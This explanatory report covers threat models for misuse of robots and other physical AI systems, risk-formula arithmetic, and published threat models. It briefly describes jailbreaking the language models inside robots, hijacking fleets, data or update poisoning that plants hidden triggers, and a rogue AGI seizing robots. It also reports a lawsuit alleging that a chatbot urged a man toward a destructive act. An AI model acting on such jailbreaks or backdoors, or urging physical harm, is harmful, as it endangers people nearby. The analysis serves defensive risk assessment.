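# Misuse of robots and other physical AI systems: threat models and the evidence on capability and intent

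## What counts as a physical AI system, and what is a threat model?

A physical AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the direction of AI software. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, autonomous drones and humanoid robots. Misuse means deliberately using such a machine to cause harm. Analysts write threat models to judge how serious a particular kind of misuse is. A threat model is a structured account of who might cause the harm, why, by what means, what weakness they would exploit and what the result would be.

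On 24 October 2023, Oregon State University had 75 food delivery robots on its Corvallis campus, all from Starship Technologies. At 12:17 p.m., the university's dispatchers warned staff of a bomb threat in the robots and told them to keep away. *Public Safety notifies OSU personnel of Starship robot bomb threat*, in the student newspaper The Daily Barometer, reports that officers closed an intersection and isolated the robots remotely, and that a detection dog checked all 75, none of which held an explosive. Shortly before 4 p.m., the university announced an arrest, which The Star's *Person suspected of making food delivery robot bomb threat* (2023) also reported. According to Starship, a student had sent the threat over social media and later called it a joke and a prank.

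To make those robots dangerous on purpose, somebody would have had to want people hurt, not merely frightened. That person would also have needed access to one of the robots, a weapon or some other way to injure people with it, people close by, and enough time before the operator noticed. Hardly any of this depends on how intelligent the robot is. AI changes the threat only where it supplies a missing condition, for instance by letting a person with no piloting skill send a machine to a chosen place.

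### What the term covers

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Physical AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that people often use "physical AI" and "embodied AI" interchangeably, although some writers use "physical AI" slightly more broadly to include systems without a body. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place embodied AI where classical robots overlap with software agents. A factory arm falls outside that overlap because it has little capacity to reason, and a chatbot does because it has no body. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device.

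The definition of a physical AI system determines which evidence counts in a study of misuse. CSET points out that the leading international robotics association does not class drones or autonomous cars as robots. A study that followed this convention would leave out the drones that armed groups already fly. *What Is Physical AI*, published by IQT, an investment firm with close ties to the US intelligence agencies, excludes machines that run mainly on fixed rules and includes some systems that consist only of software. That definition may suit an investor looking for new technology, but it is less suited to studying physical harm, because a drone on a fixed route can hit a person as hard as one steered by a learned model.

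Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that not every robot is an embodied AI system. Robotics also includes machines that a human operates at a distance and machines that repeat a programmed routine. These fall outside the definition above, but an assessment of AI misuse still has to consider them because they show what an attacker can already do without AI. Analysts use the term "uplift" for what AI adds beyond those existing means.

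### Three kinds of control

A human steers a remotely piloted machine from a distance, usually by watching its camera feed. The pilot supplies the judgement and skill, and can generally attend to only a few machines at a time. A pre-programmed machine does a job that somebody fixed in advance, such as flying a set route or welding the same seam. It needs no pilot, but it copes badly with anything its programmers did not foresee. Self-driving cars and delivery robots are more adaptable, because learned software recognises obstacles and plans a path around them. Their job is still fixed, though, so they are closer to pre-programmed machines than their reputation suggests. A machine directed by a general AI model can accept a new task in ordinary words and work out the steps itself.

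Real machines mix these arrangements. The Oregon State robots ran routine errands, yet staff could isolate them from a distance when the alarm came.

A general model can control a robot in two ways. One is as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Formally, the model is a policy π(A | o), where o consists of the camera images, the instruction and the current position of the robot's joints, and A is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out one sequence while the model computes the next, which matters because many of these models compute only a few times a second, while a robot needs new commands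 tens of times a second.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, give a concrete instance. Their simulated robot has a wheeled base and two arms. The model reads three cameras and plans 30 actions at a time, each of them a set of 21 numbers for the base, torso, arms and grippers. (It departs from the usual pattern in one respect: it uses a learned code for each household task in place of a typed instruction.)

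The other way is to control the robot with a large language model agent, which chooses among the robot's existing skills, writes control code, or sends commands to a simpler low-level controller. Larchenko and colleagues also tried this, giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tools for observing the scene and moving the robot. On 14 tasks, the agent's average score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the vision-language-action model, where 1 means the robot met every goal of the task. The team had picked those 14 tasks because the agent did better on them in earlier trials, and all the tests were in simulation. The result shows that a general language model can control a robot body through a long household task, but it doesn't establish that the language model is the better controller overall.

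Kadam and Parsa's survey reports that at least one model of this family handles four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars, so progress on one kind of body may carry over to others. The smaller models, with under a billion parameters, run on consumer graphics cards, so people can use them without going through a company's servers, where the company could watch for abuse. However, the survey also reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, and this unreliability would affect an attacker as much as any other user.

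### The parts of a threat model

The vocabulary of threat modelling predates current robots. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) defines an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to; "actor" is a more neutral word. Intent is the desire or design to carry out a type of attack or to attack a type of target. Capability is the ability to attack by a particular method. A vulnerability is a physical feature or way of operating that leaves something open to exploitation. Consequence is the effect of the event, which analysts commonly measure in human, economic and psychological terms and by the damage to an organisation's mission. Opportunity also belongs on this list, meaning access to the machine and the target, and enough time for the attack.

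DHS ties both capability and intent to particular kinds of attack, so showing that a group wants to shoot people does not show that it wants to use a robot, or that it could. DHS also calls an actor a "threat" only if it has both intent and capability, while an "adversary" may have only the intent.

The table applies the six parts to Oregon State, and then to the attack that the message falsely announced.

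| Part | The incident of October 2023 | A real attack with the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A student, according to Starship | Somebody prepared to injure people on campus |
| Intent | Apparently to cause alarm; a joke, by the student's own account | An aim to injure, and the willingness to use a robot for it |
| Capability | A social media account | A working weapon and the skill to use it with this machine |
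| Opportunity | Available to anyone online | Access to a robot, unobserved, with people near it |
| Vulnerability | Officials could not dismiss the message without checking every robot | A gap in the operator's control of the fleet |
| Consequence | A closed junction, cancelled orders, an afternoon of worry | Injuries or deaths |

The incident depended on little more than the robots being everywhere on campus and the story being believable. The attack in the right-hand column required several things for which that day's reports contain no evidence. An analyst who started from the machine, a closed box that travels unattended among students, and imagined the worst consequence could easily have written an alarming paper. Such a paper would have entries for vulnerability and consequence but none for actor, intent and capability, and it would rank far-fetched attacks next to likely ones. Some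 analysts also assign numbers to the parts and multiply them, but the list is useful even without the arithmetic because it makes the empty rows easy to see.

### Three routes to harm

Public discussion tends to conflate three ways AI could be involved in a physical attack. An attacker may use a machine they bought or built, hijack one that belongs to someone else, or ask an AI model for advice and then carry out the attack by hand or with ordinary tools. The third kind of attack may not involve a robot.

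The obstacles differ by route. Attackers who own the machine have full access and can practise in private, but they are limited by what it can do and by any safeguards the manufacturer has built in. A hijacker gets a machine that is already among the public, but has to find a vulnerability and keep control for long enough to use the machine. An operator's ability to isolate a fleet remotely, as at Oregon State, is a defence against hijacking but not against a robot that the attacker owns. When someone seeks advice from a model, the question is uplift, meaning whether the model's answer enables them to do something that a search engine, a manual or an experienced accomplice would not.

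Evidence about one route is therefore weak evidence about another. If a terrorist group drops explosives from a drone that one of its members pilots, it has demonstrated intent and the capability to use that type of machine. The attack provides no evidence about whether a stranger can take over a delivery fleet. If researchers take control of a robot in their laboratory, very possibly with the owner's permission and physical access to the robot, they have demonstrated a vulnerability but learned nothing about who would want to do the same in the street. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers and concludes that "deeper capability entails broader risk", because every new ability gives an attacker something more to interfere with. This finding concerns opportunities for attack and doesn't establish how many people are looking for them.

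Jailbreaking, which means getting an AI model to disregard its safety rules, often causes confusion because it can occur on all three routes. Perlo and colleagues report research in which commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants were vulnerable to jailbreaking because of the language models inside them. An owner might jailbreak their own robot and an intruder might jailbreak someone else's, but demonstrating the first doesn't show that an intruder could reach the machine. A model's behavior as a chatbot also doesn't establish how it will behave in a robot. Feng and colleagues observe that an instruction with no explicitly harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement, so a filter that works well on text may miss it.

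Weak evidence still has some value, and evidence of intent probably carries over better than other kinds. People who want to kill and find one method blocked may try another. The DHS lexicon calls this threat shifting, which can mean delaying an attack, choosing a different target, adding resources or changing the method. It says attackers can often shift without difficulty, as when drug dealers move a few blocks away from a corner occupied by police. In other cases, shifting brings delay, complexity or closer scrutiny from the authorities. A group's record with drones is therefore a good reason to ask whether it would use AI-directed robots, but it does not settle the question.

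### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse requires someone who intends harm, but a robot can also hurt people without anyone intending it. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) describes robots that too often fail to follow the rules of the road or the pavement. That is a safety problem, which DHS would class as an accidental hazard because it arises from negligence, error or unintended failure. A company that deploys a robot it knows is unreliable may be grossly negligent, and a court may treat it severely, but it is not misusing the robot in this sense.

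The damage often doesn't show whether it was deliberate. Feng and colleagues give the example of the laser sensors that many vehicles use to detect obstacles. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure and the same collision. Telling the two apart takes evidence about the people involved, such as messages, purchases or a confession.

Loss of control is a third possibility, in which an AI system acts on aims that no person gave it and that the people responsible for it would reject. Perlo and colleagues, in a taxonomy that runs from physical to social risks, count misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidental harm. There is a case for that, since no human intended the result, but keeping it separate is useful because the evidence is different. Evidence of a terrorist group's intent comes from its statements, plots and arrests, while evidence of an AI system's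 aims comes from experiments on the system. If a person orders a robot to injure somebody and the AI model works out the method, that is still misuse, because the aim came from the person. It is an accident if the robot injures someone because it misread a harmless order.

Harm that people do to robots, or cause by getting in their way, is also out of scope. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested a 78-year-old woman for blocking a delivery robot, which she had done habitually, according to Sottile (2026) in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*. She acted deliberately, but she was obstructing the robot rather than using it to cause harm.

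Open warfare between states raises separate legal and moral questions and does not count as misuse here, but it is evidence of what machines can do. In *Embodied AI*, a Hudson Institute report, Sobolik writes that pre-positioned Israeli drones attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers in June 2025, and that Ukraine ran a similar operation against Russia the same year. Intelligence services planned these attacks with the money, staff and secrecy of a state. A lone attacker or small group with the same drones would lack most of those advantages.

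## How are capability and intent combined into one assessment?

The DHS rule that a threat needs both intent and capability can rule out some actors, but it doesn't rank those that remain. To decide where to spend money, analysts usually score intent and capability separately and multiply the scores.

J. David Singer, an American political scientist, published the best-known version in 1958. His article *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* dealt with governments that arm against each other, and he expressed the alarm one government feels about another as a formula:

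perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, so the result is zero if either is zero. Adding them would give a high score to a well-armed ally. The formula describes how threatened a government will feel, which may be quite different from how likely an attack is.

Homeland-security analysts use three terms:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

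The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's training page *Definition of Risk* calls this product "a widely used approach". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 articles and reports and finds that the literature generally defines terrorism risk by these three components, though it does not always multiply them.

The American research organisation RAND gave each term an exact meaning in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005):

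- threat = P(attack occurs)
- vulnerability = P(attack results in damage | attack occurs)
- consequence = E(damage | attack occurs and results in damage)

P is a probability, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given that". All three terms refer to one type of attack on one target within a stated period, and one type of damage. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone attacks a festival with a drone this year, a 1 in 5 chance that such an attack injures anyone, and an average of ten injuries if it does. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 10, or an average of 0.02 injuries for the year.

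Singer's two terms, capability and intent, are both part of "threat", because an attack requires some of each. Capability also affects vulnerability, because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past the same defences. An AI system that made attackers more capable could therefore raise both threat and vulnerability, two of the three terms, and an analyst who revised only one would understate the change.

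### Two robot scenarios with the same score

Intent here means the chance of an attempt within a year, and capability means the chance that an attempt would injure somebody. In a hypothetical example, a robotics workshop has staff who could easily make a machine injure someone, but almost certainly none of them wants to. A violent group badly wants to injure people with a robot but has hardly any idea how.

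| | Robotics workshop | Violent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Intent | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Product if capability rises by 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Product if intent rises by 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

The two cases have the same score but differ in almost every other way. A new AI tool that made robots easier to misuse would multiply the group's score by ten and leave the workshop's nearly unchanged. One employee with a grievance would do the reverse. Restricting access to machines might hold back the group, while the workshop needs colleagues who notice when something is wrong. A reader who sees only the combined score of 0.009 can't tell which measure each case needs.

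The score also depends on the number that is hardest to estimate. If 0.01 is a guess and the true value could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, each product could be from 0.0009 to 0.09.

Averaging the consequences also hides the difference between a small harm and a much larger but less likely one. A yearly 1 in 10 chance of one death and a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. RAND acknowledges that an average often misrepresents the risk of rare and extreme events, but uses it for simplicity and because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions when there is so little history.

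Everyday assessments use cruder arithmetic. Riedman, who writes a newsletter on risk and security, describes assessments of schools, stadiums and local parks in which the assessor scores each term from 1 to 5. Because the scale has no zero, a scenario that nobody intends still scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 if it gets top marks for vulnerability and consequence. A scenario with determined attackers, an open target and trivial damage gets the same score. Scoring this way loses the main advantage of multiplying, which is that the result should be zero when any condition is missing.

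Finer scales also cause problems. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes a demonstration with made-up data for part of Chicago, in which a protection index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 and officials reported "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The reviewers could not tell what had fallen by 31 per cent. They also noted that if the figures were accurate only to within 20 per cent, the true order of the two scores could be reversed.

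### Cox's criticism

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that the formula, among other faults, fails to adjust for correlations among its terms. Better data alone would not fix this problem.

A small example shows how much this can matter. On half of all days, somebody is ready to hijack a delivery robot and hurt people with it, so threat is 1 on those days and 0 on the rest. On half of all days, the fleet has a flaw that would let them succeed, so vulnerability is also 1 or 0. Each averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. The true figure depends on how the days line up:

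- If the two are unrelated, they coincide on a quarter of days, and 0.25 is right.
- If the attacker is ready exactly when the flaw is open, the true average is 0.5, twice the formula's answer.
- If the flaw is open only when nobody is ready to attack, the true average is 0, and the formula reports a risk that does not exist.

The average of T × V equals the average of T times the average of V, plus their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here the covariance can lie anywhere between −0.25 and +0.25. Two analysts could estimate both averages perfectly and still not know the covariance, which they need to calculate the average of T × V.

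For floods and earthquakes, an analyst can often treat the terms in a risk estimate as unrelated, but attackers look for weak points, so the chance of an attack can depend on its chance of success. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. If that chance varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, a defender who tests the system on random days will find an average of 0.5, while an attacker who waits for 0.9 or better will succeed 95 per cent of the time, after an average wait of ten days. Defenders can also fix flaws when they hear of a plot, which lowers the chance of success when an attack is more likely. The correlation can therefore favour either side, but it is seldom safe to assume that it is zero.

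Brown and Cox also show how ignoring the attacker's choices can misdirect a budget. In their example, an attacker must choose between two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Plan B looks like the attacker's better bet, so a conventional analysis puts the whole budget there. But the attacker may investigate before choosing, and drop a plan that turns out to be hopeless. Working through the cases with their figures gives these expected deaths:

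| What the attacker finds out first | Defend B only | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B alone is best only if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out does better by splitting the budget, because the worst outcome is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this sort of choice, called robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what is known and then picks the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest.

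Records of past attacks can also mislead when attackers of different skill favour different methods. In a hypothetical record of about 2,100 attacks, type B works better than type A for both elite attackers (91 per cent success against 50) and ordinary ones (10 per cent against 5). Overall, however, type A succeeds 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent, because elite attackers made nearly all their attempts with A and ordinary attackers made most of theirs with B. If a defender relied on these totals and blocked A, attackers of either kind who switched to B would succeed about twice as often as before. Similarly, a poor record for robot attacks would be weak evidence about the method if most of the people who had tried it were incompetent.

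### What the defenders of the formula reply

Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 defence of probabilistic methods prompted Brown and Cox's criticism, argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a reactor or a terrorist.

RAND's version of the formula already uses the chance of damage *given* that an attack occurs. In the delivery-fleet example, an analyst who follows that definition asks how often the flaw is open on the days when somebody attacks. If the answer is "always", the result is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and if it is "never", the result is 0. Both are correct. The covariance problem therefore comes from multiplying averages that were collected separately, not from multiplication itself.

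The conditional figure is harder to find because it requires some knowledge of how attackers choose. Ezell replied to his critics that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of information that only the terrorists have. They also cited an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting crises. Its developers found that naive models, which relied largely on whether a conflict was already under way, came close to the targets of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Such models miss new conflicts, the ones people need to be warned about.

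Ezell also objected that toy examples do not show that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. A counterexample does refute the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but it cannot show how often the formula misranks them in practice. A defender with a deadline may also reasonably prefer a rough ranking to none.

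The National Research Council took a middle position. It judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break down risk and advised DHS to keep the framework, but it found that simply multiplying the three terms was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. In its view, conditional probabilities could handle dependence between the terms but could not so easily represent feedback, where a decision that changes one term leads the attacker to change another. This judgment seems right for robots too, because almost every figure would be a guess and a new safeguard might lead an attacker to switch to a different machine. The framework also has a practical use that Cox's criticism doesn't rule out. RAND notes that each term corresponds to a kind of remedy: pursuing attackers reduces threat, hardening the target reduces vulnerability, and emergency preparation reduces consequences.

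### Planning from capability or from intent

Analysts who distrust multiplying capability by intent can plan from capability alone, asking what an adversary could do and preparing for that, whatever the adversary seems to want. Intent is easy to hide and can change in a week, while a new safety standard or a redesigned control system may take years, so defenders who wait for clear hostile intent may start too late. Brown and Cox report that the US military tests the resilience of infrastructure against worst-case attacks based on what adversaries can do, without first guessing which attack is most likely.

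Some civilian agencies have moved partly in this direction because their estimates of threat were so weak. At the time of the 2010 review, FEMA weighted threat at 20 per cent and consequence at 80 per cent for most of its grant programmes. For some, it cut threat to 10 per cent so that assumptions about terrorists would have less effect on who got the money. It also set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant because it had too few staff to assess them all. The National Research Council observed that the result was roughly a ranking by population. This ranking is stable and takes little work to produce, but it contains very little information about terrorists.

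If an assessment leaves out intent, the list of possible threats has no natural end, because almost anything can be a weapon, including cars, kitchen knives and cans of petrol. In a DHS programme for chemical plants, more than 29,000 sites held enough of certain dangerous chemicals to require a first screening. Officials selected some 6,400 for regulation, apparently almost entirely by how many casualties an incident could cause. This removed most of the sites but still left 320 for each of the 20 inspectors the programme then had. The National Research Council also warned that analysts can produce long lists of speculative attacks whose uncertainties disrupt planning instead of helping it.

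Assessing intent helps analysts rank threats. It also provides information that counting weapons does not. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, where the century might have gone very differently if leaders had understood the extent of Nazi Germany's aims. But intent is a poor guide to actors nobody has noticed yet. When FEMA's grant formula defined threat as foreign terrorists and those they inspired, it excluded domestic terrorism entirely. A lack of past attacks also does not prove a lack of intent.

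Specifying the period an assessment covers resolves much of the dispute over whether to start from intent or capability. The National Research Council points out that short-term models can use intelligence about what an enemy intends, while longer-term planning has to prepare for many kinds of disruption, including accidents. Police deciding whom to watch this month should start from intent. Engineers designing a robot that will be on the streets for ten years cannot know who will want to misuse it in year eight, so they should start from what the robot could do. They can still set priorities by choosing measures that help against several dangers, such as a reliable way to stop a fleet remotely, which is useful against both a hijacker and a bad software update.

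### When an attack needs several steps

An analyst may also break the attack itself into steps and multiply their chances of success. The result is often reassuringly small. For a plot with five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the product is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

That calculation allows one try at each step, but someone who fails to get a program working can try again the next day. With n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.83 for five tries with a 0.3 chance each. If every step allows five tries, the chance of completing all five steps is 0.83⁵, or about 40 per cent. If the last step allows only one try, it is about 14 per cent. If any failure means starting again from the beginning, five attempts at the whole plot give only a 1.2 per cent chance of success. Anyone estimating the chance that a robot attack succeeds therefore has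 to specify, for each step, whether an attacker who fails can try again or is likely to be arrested.

Retries help only when failure is partly a matter of luck. A person who lacks a necessary skill will keep failing unless they learn something between attempts. Advice from an AI model could provide uplift here by teaching them enough that another attempt might succeed.

Steps can also depend on one another. Suppose one group in ten is competent and has a 0.9 chance of success at each of five steps, while the rest have a 0.2 chance. The average chance at a single step is 0.27, and raising that to the fifth power gives 0.14 per cent. But 5.9 per cent of groups would complete all five steps, about forty times as many, because nearly all the successes come from the competent groups. Dependence can also work against the attacker, as when extra equipment makes one step easier but increases the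 chance of discovery at the next.

The correct method is to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In this example the chances rise from 0.27 to 0.43, 0.68, 0.84 and 0.88, because a group that gets past one step is more likely to be competent. Investigators who learn that a group has completed two of the five steps should raise their estimates for the other three, even if they have learned nothing new about them.

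## Which threat models have been published for robots?

The main published threat models for robots list actors, harms or weak points in the machine, but do not estimate how likely an attack is. They differ most in their starting point. Those that start from the robot tend to include good evidence about its flaws and little about attackers. An author who starts from a terrorist group can document what the group wants, but has to guess which machines it will be able to use.

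### Hijacked robots as insiders

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), covers the widest range of attackers. It compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat, which in security usually means a person who does harm with access that an organisation gave them. Someone who hijacks a household robot doesn't have to break into the house, because the robot is already inside. The paper warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A hijacker might order a humanoid robot to assault somebody, use cars to cause collisions or traffic jams, or have drones follow people around.

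The paper crosses three kinds of actor with four levels of harm:

| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare with people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
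| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

This covers only two of the six parts of a threat model, the actor and the consequence. The labels imply intent, since an "adversary state" or a "bad actor" is hostile by definition, but capability does not appear. Stalking and a mass-casualty event (for which Vermeer and colleagues give no number) are two columns apart in the same row, with no indication of how much harder it is to kill many people than to frighten one.

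The published threat models suggest why someone might hijack a robot to hurt people. The attacker would run less risk of injury or identification, so the method might tempt people who now make threats only online. Organised groups might use it for extortion, or for anonymous assaults on political or ethnic opponents. The incentive is plausible, but it does not show that anyone intends to do this. Hijacking a robot would also pose a technical problem that most violent people don't know how to solve.

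The evidence is mainly market projections. More than 300 million people used AI tools every month in 2024, and forecasters expected that number to double by 2028. Vermeer and colleagues compare the projected numbers of AI users and robots with the size of the US federal workforce, civilian and military, and conclude that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. That ratio is a poor measure of danger, since cars also outnumber the officials who regulate them. The danger of a hijacking depends more on how many robots share a flaw and how quickly somebody can stop them. The paper describes no actual hijacking and names no group that has plotted one.

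Vermeer and colleagues discuss China separately. They fear that American dependence on Chinese companies, which include many of the leading makers of humanoid robots, would allow espionage and sabotage on a large scale. A manufacturer would have an unusual opportunity because it could update its own robots without having to break into them. Their evidence is that the Chinese government supports the industry and wants to lead it, but many governments want to lead an industry without planning to attack its customers.

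A footnote excludes robots that a hostile state builds itself and sends to war. This keeps the paper to one subject but leaves out the actors whose intent and capability are best documented, such as the states that used pre-positioned drones in 2025. The remaining cases almost all involve hijacking, the route for which the paper has the least evidence.

### What artificial general intelligence adds

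The worst cases depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. No such system existed when Vermeer and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge that experts disagree, citing a projection by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI could arrive before 2030 and surveys in which researchers expected it later.

In their model, AGI helps the attacker break into many kinds of robot and then directs the robots, so a campaign no longer needs a pilot for every few machines. They also include a "rogue AGI agent" among those who might seize the robots, though that case is loss of control rather than misuse. AI may become capable of these things at different times. A system that was good at finding security flaws and little else could break into robots long before any system could guide a humanoid robot through an unfamiliar building.

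Much of the left-hand side of the table hardly requires AGI. A stalker, for example, can already follow someone with a remotely piloted drone. The threats the paper lists in the right-hand column require robots that move freely, have dexterous hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI model. They also require a flaw common to many of these robots and an attacker who can use it before anyone regains control. A reader who thinks AGI is far away can discount that column, including the scenario of a coordinated attack through hijacked fleets, and still take the rest seriously.

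### The pyramid of controls

RAND's remedies form a pyramid, with safe design at the base, security in the middle and legal tools at the top. Under safe design, robots should fail gracefully and go somewhere harmless when they break, and a human should watch the hazardous steps of a job. Security includes protection against physical tampering as well as hacking. The legal tools include liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of features.

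Under the sample policies, regulators could keep AGI out of the controllers of mobile robots and require narrower AI there. They could cap a robot's speed or grip strength, and allow software updates only while it is docked at an authorised wired charging station. Robots could carry receivers for signals to stay away from sensitive sites or shut down safely. A malfunctioning drone would prioritise avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then finding somewhere to wait for repair.

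Some of these proposals conflict. Vermeer and colleagues would forbid wireless reception except from authorised sources, but would also require wireless links for human control, keep-away signals and shutdown. Each of those links would need protection from the hijacker it is meant to stop. Wired updating would hinder a remote intruder, but a robot would still accept a corrupted update sent through the manufacturer's own system. This gap is serious because Vermeer and colleagues are so worried about a single bad update, and particularly serious where the manufacturer is the suspect.

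Vermeer and colleagues borrow a simpler principle from cybersecurity that may do more good. Under this rule of least functionality, a robot gets only the hardware and software its job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid, regardless of who hijacked it or why. The rule also lets restrictions vary with the setting. For example, it would allow a cleaning robot in an ordinary office with few conditions, but not in the Oval Office or a military command centre.

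Despite its title, the paper takes a moderate position overall. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think companies could reduce those risks by properly applying existing good practice for securing connected machines. They find few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost, because the features that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to an attacker. Bans would also need agreement from governments and industry, inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, and malicious builders would ignore the rules. The paper argues for acting early because engineers can change designs and standards more cheaply while the industry is young.

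### Taxonomies of harm

Perlo and colleagues cover a wider range of harms in less detail. Their taxonomy divides risks into physical, informational, economic and social, and covers deliberate violence in one paragraph under physical risks. Five of that paragraph's 14 references concern military drones, military robots or the future of war. The other nine are research papers on jailbreaking and other attacks on AI models, or on defences against them. Robey, the taxonomy's second author and a specialist in the subject, co-wrote six of those nine, which shows how few people had produced the evidence by 2025.

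None of the 14 sources concerns a crime or a terrorist attack with a civilian robot. They cover only military systems and laboratory work. The taxonomy's next paragraph, on accidents, cites news reports of a robot that crushed a man to death in South Korea and another that set off a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, sending 24 workers to hospital. A short reference list cannot prove that no criminal case existed. The sources support the taxonomy's claim that jailbreaking "could allow malicious actors" to cause collisions or explosions, but they don't identify any such actors.

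The actors are clearer elsewhere in the taxonomy. Perlo and colleagues describe officials or company staff who might watch people through the sensors of household robots, and owners of large robot fleets who might gain enough power to support a coup. These people would already control the machines, so they would not need to hijack them. Vermeer and colleagues largely omit this kind of misuse, apart from their worries about Chinese suppliers. Perlo and colleagues also cite an early version of the RAND paper, so readers should not count the two as independent sources where they agree about the dangers of AGI.

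In mid-2026, the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* listed eight kinds of risk, starting with robots that pursue harmful goals because a malicious person jailbroke, hacked or retrained them. It emphasises the weakness created by running models on the robot itself, where their makers can't supervise them. Running a model on board makes sense because a lost connection could be dangerous, but it may also let an owner remove the safety training.

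The institute's central argument is that AI systems face a bottleneck in causing physical harm because they must usually persuade a human to do it, whereas a capable robot could do it directly. As an example, it cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a destructive accident at a Miami airport storage unit. The man gave up waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home.

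This argument works better for loss of control than for misuse. A person who wants to hurt others can already act physically, so a robot adds distance, anonymity or extra labour. The Physical AI Safety Institute also concedes that, for now, frontier AI systems could more easily get people to act than control a robot for the same purpose. It expects this to change because investors have put billions of dollars into general-purpose robotics. That investment is evidence about future capability, but investors have been wrong about robots before.

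Alt's *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI* covers a broader range of threats, with five scenarios: autonomous violence by a weaker side, AI-assisted development of biological weapons, machines that copy themselves and take over infrastructure, coups, and emotional manipulation by robots. These have so little in common that evidence for one is almost no help in assessing another. For example, a coup needs people with political ambitions, whereas a robot could manipulate its owner's feelings to meet a sales target. Alt acknowledges that the field still lacks good ways to reason about such risks.

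### Models that start from the machine

Engineers can study a weakness without knowing who might exploit it. Feng and colleagues divide a physical AI system into four layers. The first contains the sensors and motors. The second is the middleware, the software that carries messages between the hardware and the programs that use it. The third contains the AI models that perceive, plan and decide, and the fourth contains the cloud services that train and update those models and connect fleets.

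They then trace how a fault in one layer can end in physical harm, with three examples:

- **False sensor signals.** The AI model perceives an obstacle that isn't there, the planner reacts, and the vehicle brakes suddenly.
- **Compromised middleware.** A false command goes straight to the motors, so the AI model never has a chance to refuse it.
- **Contaminated data or updates.** The model acquires a hidden behaviour that appears only when the robot later meets a particular scene.

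Feng and colleagues present these as illustrations and say that a complete classification remains an open problem. The layers still help to test RAND's model. Deceiving a sensor generally affects one machine, or a few in the same place, while a corrupted update could reach every robot that accepts it. The mass hijacking that Vermeer and colleagues fear therefore depends heavily on the fourth layer and on how much software different fleets share. Harm that begins in that layer may also appear months later and far away, which would make the attacker harder to identify.

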